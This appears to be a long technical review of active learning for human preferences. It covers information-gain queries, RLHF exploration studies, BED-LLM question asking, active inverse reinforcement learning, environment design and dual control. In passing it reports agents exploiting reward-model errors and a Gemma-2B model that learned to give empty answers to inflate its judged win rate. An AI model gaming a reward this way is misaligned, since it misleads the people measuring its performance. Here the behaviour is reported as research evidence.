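They compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 simulated users each. Information gain learned the users' reward functions faster on all four. They then asked 15 people about the driving and tossing simulations and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had produced which question. People found the information gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to those questions.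 *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a follow-up, attributes the faster learning to fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

Another remedy is to let people say that the options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold for the smallest difference a person notices. With their threshold, someone says "about equal" 46% of the time when the options are identical and 10% of the time when one is worth 3 more than the other. This answer is itself informative, and when people can give it, identical options no longer maximise volume removal. Adding the answer improved the results of volume removal, but information gain still did better.

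The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop. If each question has a minimum number of bits it must be expected to provide to be worth asking, the learner should stop when no question meets its minimum. Waiting for a better question doesn't help, because on average later questions about the same preferences provide no more information than the best one available now. It is difficult to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of someone's time.

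All this depends on the model of how people choose, in which a question is easy whenever the options differ a lot in total reward. But a person may struggle to compare two routes that differ in speed, comfort and risk, even if one is much better for them overall. Bıyık and colleagues suggest adding a term that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature.

### Disagreement between reward models

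When the reward function is a neural network, the learner has no explicit probability distribution over the weights from which to calculate information gain. Christiano and colleagues approximated such a distribution by training several reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They generated many pairs of clips, used each model to predict which clip a person would prefer, and asked about the pairs where the predictions varied most.

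*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) writes this score as p(1 − p), where p is the share of reward models that predict a win for the first clip. This is half the formula for volume removal, with a share of votes in place of a probability. The score ignores how confident each reward model is, so it can reach its maximum for two clips that are impossible to tell apart.

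Christiano and colleagues called their rule a "crude approximation". When they tested the parts of their system separately, the rule made performance worse in some tasks. Near-identical clips may be one reason. The team suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the information instead, but left that for later work.

Another of their findings, which held up better, was that asking about the agent's current behaviour throughout training, instead of collecting all the comparisons beforehand, improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting errors in the reward model. A reward model trained only on clips of the agent's clumsy early behaviour has little basis for judging what the agent does later. The clips must be recent for this to help, but the learner can pick them at random.

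### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Recent work on language models combines fresh comparisons with a better rule for choosing them. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model to write answers that a rater would prefer. They compared four algorithms, each of which trains a reward model on the rater's choices and uses it to improve the language model:

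1. **Offline.** The original language model writes all the answers, and training begins once the rater has compared them.
2. **Periodic.** After every 25,600 choices, a new reward model and a new language model learn from all the data so far. The new language model writes the next set of answers.
3. **Online.** Both models learn from the rater's choices after every 64 prompts. The current language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them picked at random.
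4. **Information-directed.** This works like the online algorithm, but the rater sees the two answers whose comparison the reward model is most uncertain about.

To measure that uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model. They share its processing of the text, so they add less than 5% to its parameters. Each small network estimates the probability that the rater will prefer one answer to another. The algorithm considers all 120 possible pairs of the 16 answers and picks the pair whose estimates have the highest variance.

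Using probabilities instead of votes largely solves the problem of near-identical options. The variance is 0.0001 if half the networks predict 51% and half predict 49%, compared with 0.16 if they predict 90% and 10%. In one example, where the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

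The information-directed algorithm performed as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as the offline algorithm did with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier studies of active exploration used a narrower range of prompts and reported savings of two to five times.

The tenfold figure includes the gains from both online updating and choosing informative pairs. The online algorithm differs from the information-directed one mainly in picking pairs at random, so we could separate the two gains if we knew how many choices it needs to reach the same performance. Asghari and colleagues plot the results of all four algorithms and write that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration "each offer enormous gains", but they quantify only the total saving. The evidence therefore supports a benefit from choosing informative pairs, but doesn't show that this benefit alone is tenfold.

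Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for every answer. Part of their improvement over older online methods comes from this change, not from the choice of which answers the rater compares.

They also project that with a million choices, their algorithm would match offline training with a billion. The curves were fitted to at most 200,000 choices, so this assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as much data. Such projections are very sensitive to the slope of the curve. For example, suppose the rate at which a model loses comparisons is proportional to the number of labels raised to the power −0.1. Halving the rate then takes about 1,000 times as many labels, but if the power is −0.12, it takes only about 320 times as many.

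A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model trained on real human feedback, stood in for human raters in all the comparisons. It chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumed, so the learner's model of its rater had the right form. Real raters often violate that formula's assumptions. The same simulator judged the finished models, so a change that appealed to the simulator but not to people would still count as an improvement.

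### Random pairs as a strong competitor

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from choosing pairs. They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities define an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × log(P(answer | trained model) / P(answer | starting model))

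One selection method first picks the prompts for which the current model's answers have the highest entropy. Among those prompts, it picks the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is high for an answer that training has made more likely.

They compared this with picking random pairs from the same model, on tasks that measured harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Automated judges, ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5, labelled the pairs and assessed how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge they reported. With Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model they trained, and GPT-5 as the judge, the trained model won 54.7% of comparisons after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Saving many human labels would have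 justified the extra computing time of active selection, but it saved none and took 181 seconds per round of choosing and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

Active selection did sometimes prevent a model from collapsing. Oh and colleagues also tested each model on seven standard benchmarks, because a high win rate can hide serious damage. In one run, the small model Gemma-2B learned to give empty answers. The average length of its answers fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%, perhaps because the judge was a safety model and an empty answer does no harm. On the harmlessness task with this judge, random selection reduced Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 percentage points over three runs, but active selection left it unchanged. With a different judge, the average loss was 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 points with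 active selection.

This protection was unreliable. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained to follow instructions using the weakest judge, active selection reduced its accuracy by an average of 9.4 points, while random selection slightly improved it. In other cases, both methods greatly reduced accuracy. With only three runs per setting, one collapsed run can account for most of the average change.

### Why the two results differ

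Much of the apparent conflict comes from different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to training on answers from the original model. Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random pairs from the current model, a baseline much closer to Asghari and colleagues' online algorithm. If most of the tenfold saving comes from online updating, Oh and colleagues' random baseline already had that advantage.

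| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the trained model | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Training data | 200,000 prompts | 10,000 examples per task |
| Separate reward model | yes, with 100 small networks | no |
| How the method picks pairs | greatest variance in predicted choices | high-entropy prompts, then largest difference in implicit reward |
| Main baseline | answers from the original model | random pairs from the current model |

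The selection rules also favor nearly opposite kinds of pairs. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm picks comparisons on which plausible reward models disagree. Oh and colleagues' method picks pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, where the trained model's prediction is already confident. If the difference is 3, the model gives one answer a 95% chance of winning. The choice then has an entropy of only 0.28 bits, so under the model's own probabilities, a label for that pair can provide no more than 0.28 bits of information on average. A surprising answer would lead to a large correction, but the model gives it only a 5% chance. At the start of training, the trained model and the starting model are the same, so all the differences are zero and the ranking is arbitrary.

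Choosing prompts by entropy can also favor prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a poem. A model that writes varied poems is not necessarily uncertain about which ones people prefer. Entropy mixes reducible and irreducible uncertainty, which is also why using it to choose a classifier's training examples can select coin flips. Disagreement among a committee of models could separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but DPO with a single model doesn't provide that comparison.

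A separate reward model also makes each label more useful. For every 64 choices a rater makes, Asghari and colleagues' online algorithms train the language model on roughly 256 pairs of answers, using the reward model to score the pairs the rater never saw. With DPO, the language model learns only from labelled pairs. Asghari and colleagues' best method without a reward model did better than offline training but much worse than their online algorithm, which suggests that the reward model matters even when pairs are chosen at random.

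The amount of data may also matter, since a committee of reward models needs many comparisons before its disagreements are informative. Neither study tested the other's selection rule, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and acknowledge that others might do better. Their result is good evidence against that method but weaker evidence against choosing pairs in general.

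Theory gives another reason why the details of the rule matter. A comparison reveals only the difference in value between two answers, which may not be the difference the algorithm needs to learn. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies algorithms that give extra probability to answers that might turn out to be good. In its example, one answer is worth 1 and two are worth 0. The algorithm doesn't know how the two bad answers compare with the good one, so it tries the bad ones more often. But it then compares them with each other, which reveals nothing about how they compare with the good one.

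They proved that, with a probability of at least 16%, one such algorithm stays far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially. The exponent is the largest possible reward divided by the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If that ratio is 20, the bad period can last more than 200 million rounds. Always comparing new answers with those of a fixed starting model can also fail. If the starting model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, so the rater's choice provides little information. Li and Yan instead compare the current model's answers with those of its previous version, which improves as the model does.

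Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a bonus to pairs of answers that differ in ways past comparisons have rarely covered. They represent each pair by the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two answers. They report consistent improvements over several strong competitors. Their method also uses DPO, so the lack of a separate reward model doesn't rule out a benefit from exploration.

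### Asking questions in ordinary language

A comparison is a narrow kind of question. If someone asks for a film recommendation, asking whether they like slow films is often quicker than showing them pairs of titles. The learner can't score every possible question, so *BED-LLM* has a language model propose some and then estimates the information gain of each.

In the game of 20 Questions, for example, the language model first lists about 15 things the answer could be. It then writes 15 candidate questions. For each combination of a question and a possible answer to the game, it gives the probability of a "yes". These probabilities are enough to calculate the same difference of entropies as for comparisons. *BED-LLM* illustrates this with a game in which the target is a man born in the 20th century:

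| Question | Entropy of the reply (bits) | Average entropy once the target is known (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The reply to the question about metal is hard to predict, but it would be almost as hard to predict if the learner already knew who the person was. Most earlier methods for language models assumed that each target has one definite reply to every question, so they would rate this question almost as highly as the one about Europe.

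*BED-LLM* tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. A language model that knew the target answered the questions. Averaging the published success rates over all 18 combinations of model and category gives:

| How the learner picked its questions | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The model simply wrote the next question | 30% |
| The model picked the candidate that it judged most informative | 39% |
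| Entropy of the reply only | 58% |
| Full information gain | 71% |
| Full information gain, without checking the hypotheses | 27% |

The effect was sometimes much larger. Mistral-Large identified 19 of the 100 celebrities when it wrote its own questions and 91 with the full method. The same model supplied both the judgement and the probabilities behind the 39% and 71% results. These models could estimate how likely a "yes" was for each possible target, but they were poor at combining the estimates to choose a question. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help.

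The last row shows how much the result depends on the list of hypotheses. Language models often propose targets that contradict earlier replies. After learning that the target was a man associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini suggested 15 people, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The full method checks its hypotheses against every earlier question and drops any that give the actual reply a probability below 20%. Without this check, the learner chose questions to separate hypotheses it should already have ruled out. The full method also asks for the hypotheses as one varied list, because 200 separate requests mostly produced the same few famous names.

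The calculation took about 89 seconds per game with a 72-billion-parameter model, compared with 16 seconds for writing questions directly. That adds a few seconds per question, which most people would accept to answer fewer of them. When the limit was 50 questions instead of 20, the method's advantage over the others shrank, but none of them did better.

Preferences are harder to learn than the name of an animal because nobody can list all the possible tastes. *BED-LLM* tested preference learning on 200 descriptions of people's tastes in film, which a language model had written from real ratings. The learner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as an option, and then recommended ten films. A language model played the person and rated the recommendations. Choosing questions by information gain led to better-rated films than letting the model write its own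 questions, while choosing them by entropy alone gave no improvement. Even a question about someone's favourite ice cream scores highly on entropy, although the reply is useless for choosing a film.

The learner also has to choose which uncertainty a clarifying question should reduce. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of customers. A language model could write hundreds of versions that differ in their code but produce the same list, and the user doesn't care which one they get. *BED-LLM* recommends measuring uncertainty about what the program will output. The learner would then ask whether to sort by surname or by date of purchase, and not about anything that leaves the list unchanged.

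The method also considers only the next question, so it can miss one that reveals little by itself but makes a later question much more useful. A bigger gap in the evidence is that language models gave all the replies. The benefit persisted when one model asked the questions and a different one answered them, which is encouraging because a real user's replies will also differ from the learner's predictions. But the simulated film fans could consult a written description of their tastes, while real people may have to work out what they like as they answer.

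## Choosing the state in which to observe or ask

People can also reveal what they want by doing a task while the learner watches. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. The learner could copy the demonstrated actions instead, but a reward function stays useful when circumstances change. For example, a robot that knows someone wants to reach the kitchen can find another route when a door is locked.

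### Why behaviour doesn't settle the reward function

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of the differences between them are harmless. Adding 5 to the reward of every state, or doubling every reward, never changes which action is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward of zero everywhere also fits anything a perfectly rational agent does, since no action would be a mistake. The learner has to rule this reward out by assuming that the agent wants something.

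The serious problem is that two reward functions can predict the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also place some value on y, a square it passes on the way. Both explanations predict the same move from every square, so watching the agent on this grid for longer won't show which is correct.

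A demonstrator who makes some mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one, who shows only which action is best. Under the noisily rational model, mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward between actions grows, so their frequency also shows how strong the preference is. But measuring that frequency takes many observations of the same choice, and the inference fails if people's mistakes don't follow the model.

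### Asking where the best action is uncertain

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published the first active learning algorithm for this problem. Their learner can name any state and ask what the demonstrator would do there. It uses the noisily rational model, but scores each action by its Q-value, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The algorithm repeats four steps:

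1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the current belief.
2. For each one, work out how likely the demonstrator would be to take each action in each state.
3. For each state and action, sort these probabilities into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculate the entropy of the shares in the bins. Average this over the actions.
4. Ask about the state with the highest average, and update the belief.

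Suppose a corridor has ten squares. The tenth is a junction, with a door to the kitchen on the left and a door to the study on the right. The learner thinks the person is equally likely to want either room. In the first nine squares, the person would walk forward in both cases, so the probabilities for each action fall into a single bin and the entropy is zero. At the junction, turning left is almost certain under one hypothesis and almost impossible under the other. Half the probabilities fall into one bin and half into another, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The learner asks about the junction, and if the person makes no mistakes, one answer settles the matter. A learner that picks squares at random has a one in ten chance of picking the junction each time, so it needs ten queries on average. (If it never picks the same square twice, it needs 5.5.)

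This saving disappears if the learner watches whole walks, because a walk from any of the ten squares passes through the junction. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that whole demonstrations are often more natural for people. Driving in a simulator for a while is easier than saying what you would do in a series of unrelated snapshots. When the learner watches whole demonstrations, choosing where they start helps only if different starting points lead to different decisions.

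In simulations by Lopes and colleagues, the benefit of choosing states depended on how much the learner knew about the form of the reward function. When the task was to find the best point on a line, the learner's queries roughly followed bisection. On a grid of 225 squares where only the location of the goal was unknown, the learner reached the same error as random sampling with about a third as many answers. But choosing states gave no clear advantage on a grid of 100 squares where the reward of each square could vary independently. An answer about one square then provides little information about the others, so the learner has to ask about almost all of them.

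The learner could also ask for the reward of a state directly. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes that this works less well when few states have a reward, because after a few informative answers the remaining states all look alike.

### Uncertainty that isn't worth resolving

A person's next action can be unpredictable even when there is nothing to learn from it. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing a "jail", a square the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so a noisily rational demonstrator acts at random. A 2023 rule by Kweon and colleagues scores a starting state by adding up the entropy of the demonstrator's predicted actions at each step that follows. With four possible moves, the jail contributes the maximum of 2 bits at every step, and no demonstration can reduce this, so the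 learner may ask for demonstrations from the jail forever. Uncertainty sampling has the same flaw when some labels are inherently random.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this objection to the rule of Lopes and colleagues as well, but the bins in that rule seem to avoid it. If every plausible reward function gives each move in the jail a 25% chance, all the probabilities for a move fall into the same bin and the entropy is zero. Bajgar and colleagues object more convincingly that the learner may keep asking about a state where it already knows the best action. If the probability of turning left could be anything from 60% to 95%, turning left is best either way. A robot that only has to act well doesn't need the exact figure, though a biologist studying what motivates a mouse might still want it.

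*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore chooses states by how much the learner's current policy might lose. For each state, it calculates a pessimistic estimate of the loss from starting there, such as a value that the true loss has only a 5% chance of exceeding. It asks about the state with the highest estimate and stops when all the estimates are below a safety threshold. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the loss may come from a later decision. In the corridor, if delay carries no penalty, a learner that has guessed the wrong door loses the same amount from any of the ten squares. All ten squares then have the same estimate, although only the answer at the junction would help.

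Their own method, PAC-EIG, chooses the demonstration with the highest information gain about whether the current policy makes mistakes. In each state, it compares every alternative action with the one the policy would take. The alternative may be no better, better by less than a small margin, or better by at least that margin. The margin depends on the total loss ε that the user will accept:

margin = ε × (1 − γ)

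Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If γ is 0.9, the weights of the current step and all future steps add up to 10, so a policy that loses less than 0.1 at every step loses less than 1 in total. Bajgar and colleagues bound the expected number of demonstrations needed to achieve this with a given confidence. Theirs is the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with demonstrators who make mistakes, though it assumes that the learner knows β and how actions change the state.

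### When the learner has to travel

Often a learner has to reach a state before it can ask about it, and it may not know where its actions lead. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) explains that this uncertainty makes a demonstrator's advice harder to interpret. A demonstrator may prefer treasure to a carrot, yet recommend the path to the carrot because the treasure is too hard to reach. The learner can't work out that preference without exploring the paths.

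Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps track of how uncertain the reward function is in each state, and plans its exploration to reduce this uncertainty as much as possible by the next update. It concentrates on states that a good policy might plausibly visit. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most proportional to

H⁵ × R² × S × A / ε²

where H is the number of steps in an episode, R the largest possible reward, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable loss. Lindner and colleagues proved the same bound for a learner that can name any state and samples them all evenly. The need to travel therefore doesn't worsen the guarantee.

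It can still make a large difference in practice, because the bound is only an upper limit. In one simulation, the learner started where four paths met, and only one path led to a reward. Lindner and colleagues counted the samples needed to bring the loss below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies:

| How the learner collected samples | Average number needed |
|---|---|
| Named any state, sampling evenly | 1,900 |
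| Travelled, using AceIRL | 10,780 |
| Travelled at random | 17,840 |
| Travelled to wherever uncertainty was highest | 24,180 |

Heading for the states with the highest uncertainty worked worse than exploring at random. The learner explored for 50 episodes between updates, and this simpler rule did not account for how much the early episodes would reduce the uncertainty. It also led the learner to states that no good policy would visit. On a small grid, AceIRL needed 48 samples and random exploration needed 45, so planning the route gave no advantage there.

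### Redesigning the environment

Visiting more states or asking about actions can't reveal whether the agent on Amin and Singh's grid values y, because it moves the same way whether or not it does. But if someone builds walls that make x far away and y close, an agent that values y may go to y instead. The distance at which it switches from x to y also shows how much more it values x than y.

Amin and Singh proved how much this can achieve if the learner may change the environment in any way it likes. They assume that the agent is perfectly rational and that the learner sees what it would do in every state. The learner then proceeds as follows:

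1. Pair up the states, and let the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. Do the same for the worst.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. If it gambles, the state is worth at most p on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjust p by bisection.

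One environment can contain a separate choice for every state, so all the bisections run at the same time. The number of environments needed grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

Nobody can rebuild a real building this freely, so Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only place walls on a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The learner picked the maze expected to rule out the most reward functions if the agent's behaviour was as uninformative as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error for any square was 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards. With a single maze, even the best setting they tried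 left an error above 5.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where the learner's uncertainty would cost it the most. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected loss under the current belief:

score = smallest value, over all policies, of the average over reward functions of (best possible total reward − the policy's total reward)

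In the corridor, any policy could end up in the wrong room, so the score is positive. If a wall blocked the study door, a policy could reach only the kitchen, and the score would be zero. The learner should therefore leave both doors open. States that no good policy would visit in any of the environments don't affect the score, so the learner doesn't waste demonstrations on them.

In a maze with three possible goals, this method located all three after the learner had chosen three layouts and seen two demonstrations in each. In a fixed maze the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, and three random layouts didn't reveal all the goals either. Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested the method on harder simulated tasks, mostly controlling a moving body. Every method received 50 demonstrations, and the test environments differed from those in which the demonstrations took place. In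 the results, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 that of the expert:

| Task | Reward learned from chosen environments | From random environments | From one environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Having several environments helped in nearly every case, but choosing them well helped in only two of the four tasks. Random environments did slightly better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. On Swimmer, it was best not to infer a reward function, since the expert's actions worked just as well when gravity and body shape changed.

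Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a guarantee. Their learner picks the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. After a warm-up in which the learner takes the environments in turn, its worst loss across them shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. The learner must know how each environment works and which features the reward depends on.

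The warm-up mostly hindered the learner in Villin and colleagues' experiments. With 100 random mazes to choose from, a learner that skipped it did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. With the warm-up, the learner needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. In another experiment, the learners saw 100 demonstrations in environments that differed from each other to varying degrees. The worst loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.126 without the warm-up, 0.136 with it, 0.165 with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and 0.196 when the learner took the environments in turn. When the environments were all about equally different, the four results were between 0.029 and 0.033, so it hardly mattered how the learner chose.

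The learner often picked mazes in which no goal was reachable. These mazes were still informative, because the simulated demonstrator wandered evenly around them, which showed that none of the reachable squares was better than the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues had said that such mazes provide no information. A real person might stand still or give up, and the learner could then draw the wrong conclusion.

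### Showing people hypothetical behaviour

Some of the most informative situations are too dangerous to create. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by generating imaginary behaviour and asking a user to judge it. Their method first learns a simulator from records of how the environment behaves. It then searches for sequences of states and actions that maximise

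usefulness + λ × log(probability of the sequence under the simulator)

A high λ keeps the sequences realistic, while a low one allows stranger and possibly more informative ones. The user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict these labels. The method measures usefulness in four ways, and generates a separate sequence for each:

- disagreement among the networks, to find behaviour they can't yet judge
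- high predicted reward, to find bad behaviour that the networks wrongly consider good
- low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour
- difference from the sequences the user has already labelled

In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. The networks learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent visiting any, and the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods limited their queries to what the agent had done in training. They didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

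Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that a learner would miss the trap in ordinary experience. When the test conditions matched the training conditions, their method did no better than the others on navigation or on classifying handwritten digits, and sometimes did worse. It did do better in a car-racing game with matching conditions, where the learner rarely encountered unsafe states unless it looked for them. In that game, the method worked best when the imagined sequences had to be fully realistic. People can find strange driving sequences hard to interpret, although the users in all these experiments were programs that knew the true rewards.

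*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people, on a task where the agent collected objects in a 3D world. Contractors provided safe demonstrations for the simulator and then judged the imagined behaviour. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that people can judge imagined behaviour, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing which behaviour to show them.

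### When a chosen state misleads

A learner looks for states where earlier demonstrations leave the right action unclear, but these are often states that the demonstrator rarely visits and may handle less well. Suppose a driver chooses the right action only 30% of the time on ice, but the learner assumes 90%. If the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses that predict different actions on ice, seeing the driver act once raises the probability of one hypothesis to 90%, and 70% of the time that hypothesis is wrong. A second identical mistake raises it to 99%. Repeating the query corrects occasional mistakes, but when the person is usually wrong, it makes the learner more confident in the wrong hypothesis.

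Villin and colleagues proved that their guarantees still hold for an imperfect demonstrator, with an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator is from optimal. More demonstrations don't remove this error. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a learner can estimate β from the demonstrations instead of assuming it. But a single β for all states can't describe someone who drives well on dry roads and badly on ice.

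A chosen state can also be irrelevant because it never arises in use. Suppose one state arises once in 1,000 days and a wrong decision there loses 10 points, while another arises daily and a wrong decision there loses 1 point. The expected loss from not knowing what to do is 0.01 points a day in the rare state and 1 point a day in the common one, so the learner should ask about the common one first. If a mistake in the rare state lost 10,000 points, the learner should ask about the rare one first. A learner that considers only how uncertain the best action is would treat the two states alike.

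If the person can't perform well in the important state, the learner can ask for a judgement instead of a demonstration. Bajgar and colleagues say that comparisons are useful when good demonstrations are hard to give. For example, a driver who can't steer out of a skid can still say which of two cars handled it better.

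## Weighing what an action teaches against what it costs

A driver who brakes gently on an icy road slows the car and also learns something about how slippery the road is. Feldbaum's dual control deals with actions like this. In *On a class of dual control learning systems*, Feldbaum (1964) described a controller that combines trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with directive ones, which bring the system to the required state. The most informative action is often not the one that does the job best, so the controller has to decide how much performance to give up for information.

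### Best guesses, caution and probing

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the choice with a very simple system. In one version of it, a controller wants to bring a position x to 0, and each action u has this effect:

new position = x + b × u + noise

The controller doesn't know b, the strength of its own actions. It has an estimate μ with variance σ². If actions cost nothing in themselves, two simple rules are

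best guess: u = −x / μ

cautious: u = −μx / (μ² + σ²)

The best-guess rule, which control theorists call certainty equivalence, acts as if the estimate were correct. The cautious rule minimises the expected squared distance from 0 after the next step, so it chooses a smaller action when b is more uncertain.

Suppose x is 10, the estimate of b is 1 with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The best-guess controller picks −10 and typically misses by about 100, because the true b is often 10 away from the estimate. Observing the miss cuts the estimate's standard deviation from 10 to 0.5. The cautious controller picks −0.1, so the position stays near 10 and the estimate's standard deviation only falls to 9.8. Greater uncertainty about b makes this controller act less, and smaller actions reveal less about b. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

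A probing controller also takes into account how its next action will affect later ones, and it will accept a worse position now if a better estimate of b makes up for that later. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) compared all three types of controller in seven simulated two-step problems. In one problem, the estimate of b was zero, so it gave no indication of which direction an action would push. The best-guess and cautious controllers both did nothing at the first step, and their average cost was 24.10. The probing controller acted at the first step and had an average cost of 18.70, close to the optimum of 17.60.

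In the other six problems, the cautious controller had a lower cost than the probing one, and in five of them its cost was within half a percent of the optimum. Probing could add little because the controllers had to act at the first step anyway and learned about b as a side effect. With only two steps, only one later decision could benefit from that learning. The probing controller also used an approximation, so these results don't show that ideal probing would have done worse.

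The need to probe usually fades as data accumulate. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit optimal controller for a class of single-input systems, assuming the worst case for both disturbances and unknown parameters. The controller adds random variation to its actions while it has too little data, then acts on its best estimate once it has enough.

### Planning over beliefs

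The exact way to balance the two effects is to treat the learner's belief as part of the situation it plans for. If V(b) is the best total reward the learner can expect from belief b, then

V(b) = largest value, over actions a, of [expected reward of a + average over observations of V(belief after a and the observation)]

The first term covers what the action achieves immediately, and the second covers what follows, including any better decisions that the new belief makes possible. Information needs no separate reward, because the second term already includes its benefits.

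Suppose a car gains 10 points by merging into the next lane if the driver there yields, loses 30 if the driver doesn't, and gets 0 for waiting. If the chance that the driver will yield is 60%, merging is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 points on average, so without more information the car should wait. It should merge only if the chance of yielding is above 75%.

The car can also probe by edging towards the lane and watching whether the other driver slows down. Suppose a driver who intends to yield slows down 90% of the time, and one who doesn't intend to yield slows down 10% of the time. There is a 58% chance that the driver slows down, which raises the chance of yielding to 93% and makes merging worth about 7.2 points. If the driver doesn't slow down, the chance of yielding falls to 14% and the car waits. On average, the probe is worth 0.58 × 7.2, or 4.2 points, so the car should probe if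 doing so loses fewer points than that.

In realistic problems, the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) give two reasons in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. The first is the number of possible histories. With ten actions and ten observations per step, there are 10⁴⁰ histories of 20 steps. The learner can summarise each history as a belief, but the second reason is the number of beliefs. With 20 hidden states, the learner has to plan for 20 million beliefs if it rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, and about 5 × 10²¹ if it rounds to the nearest hundredth.

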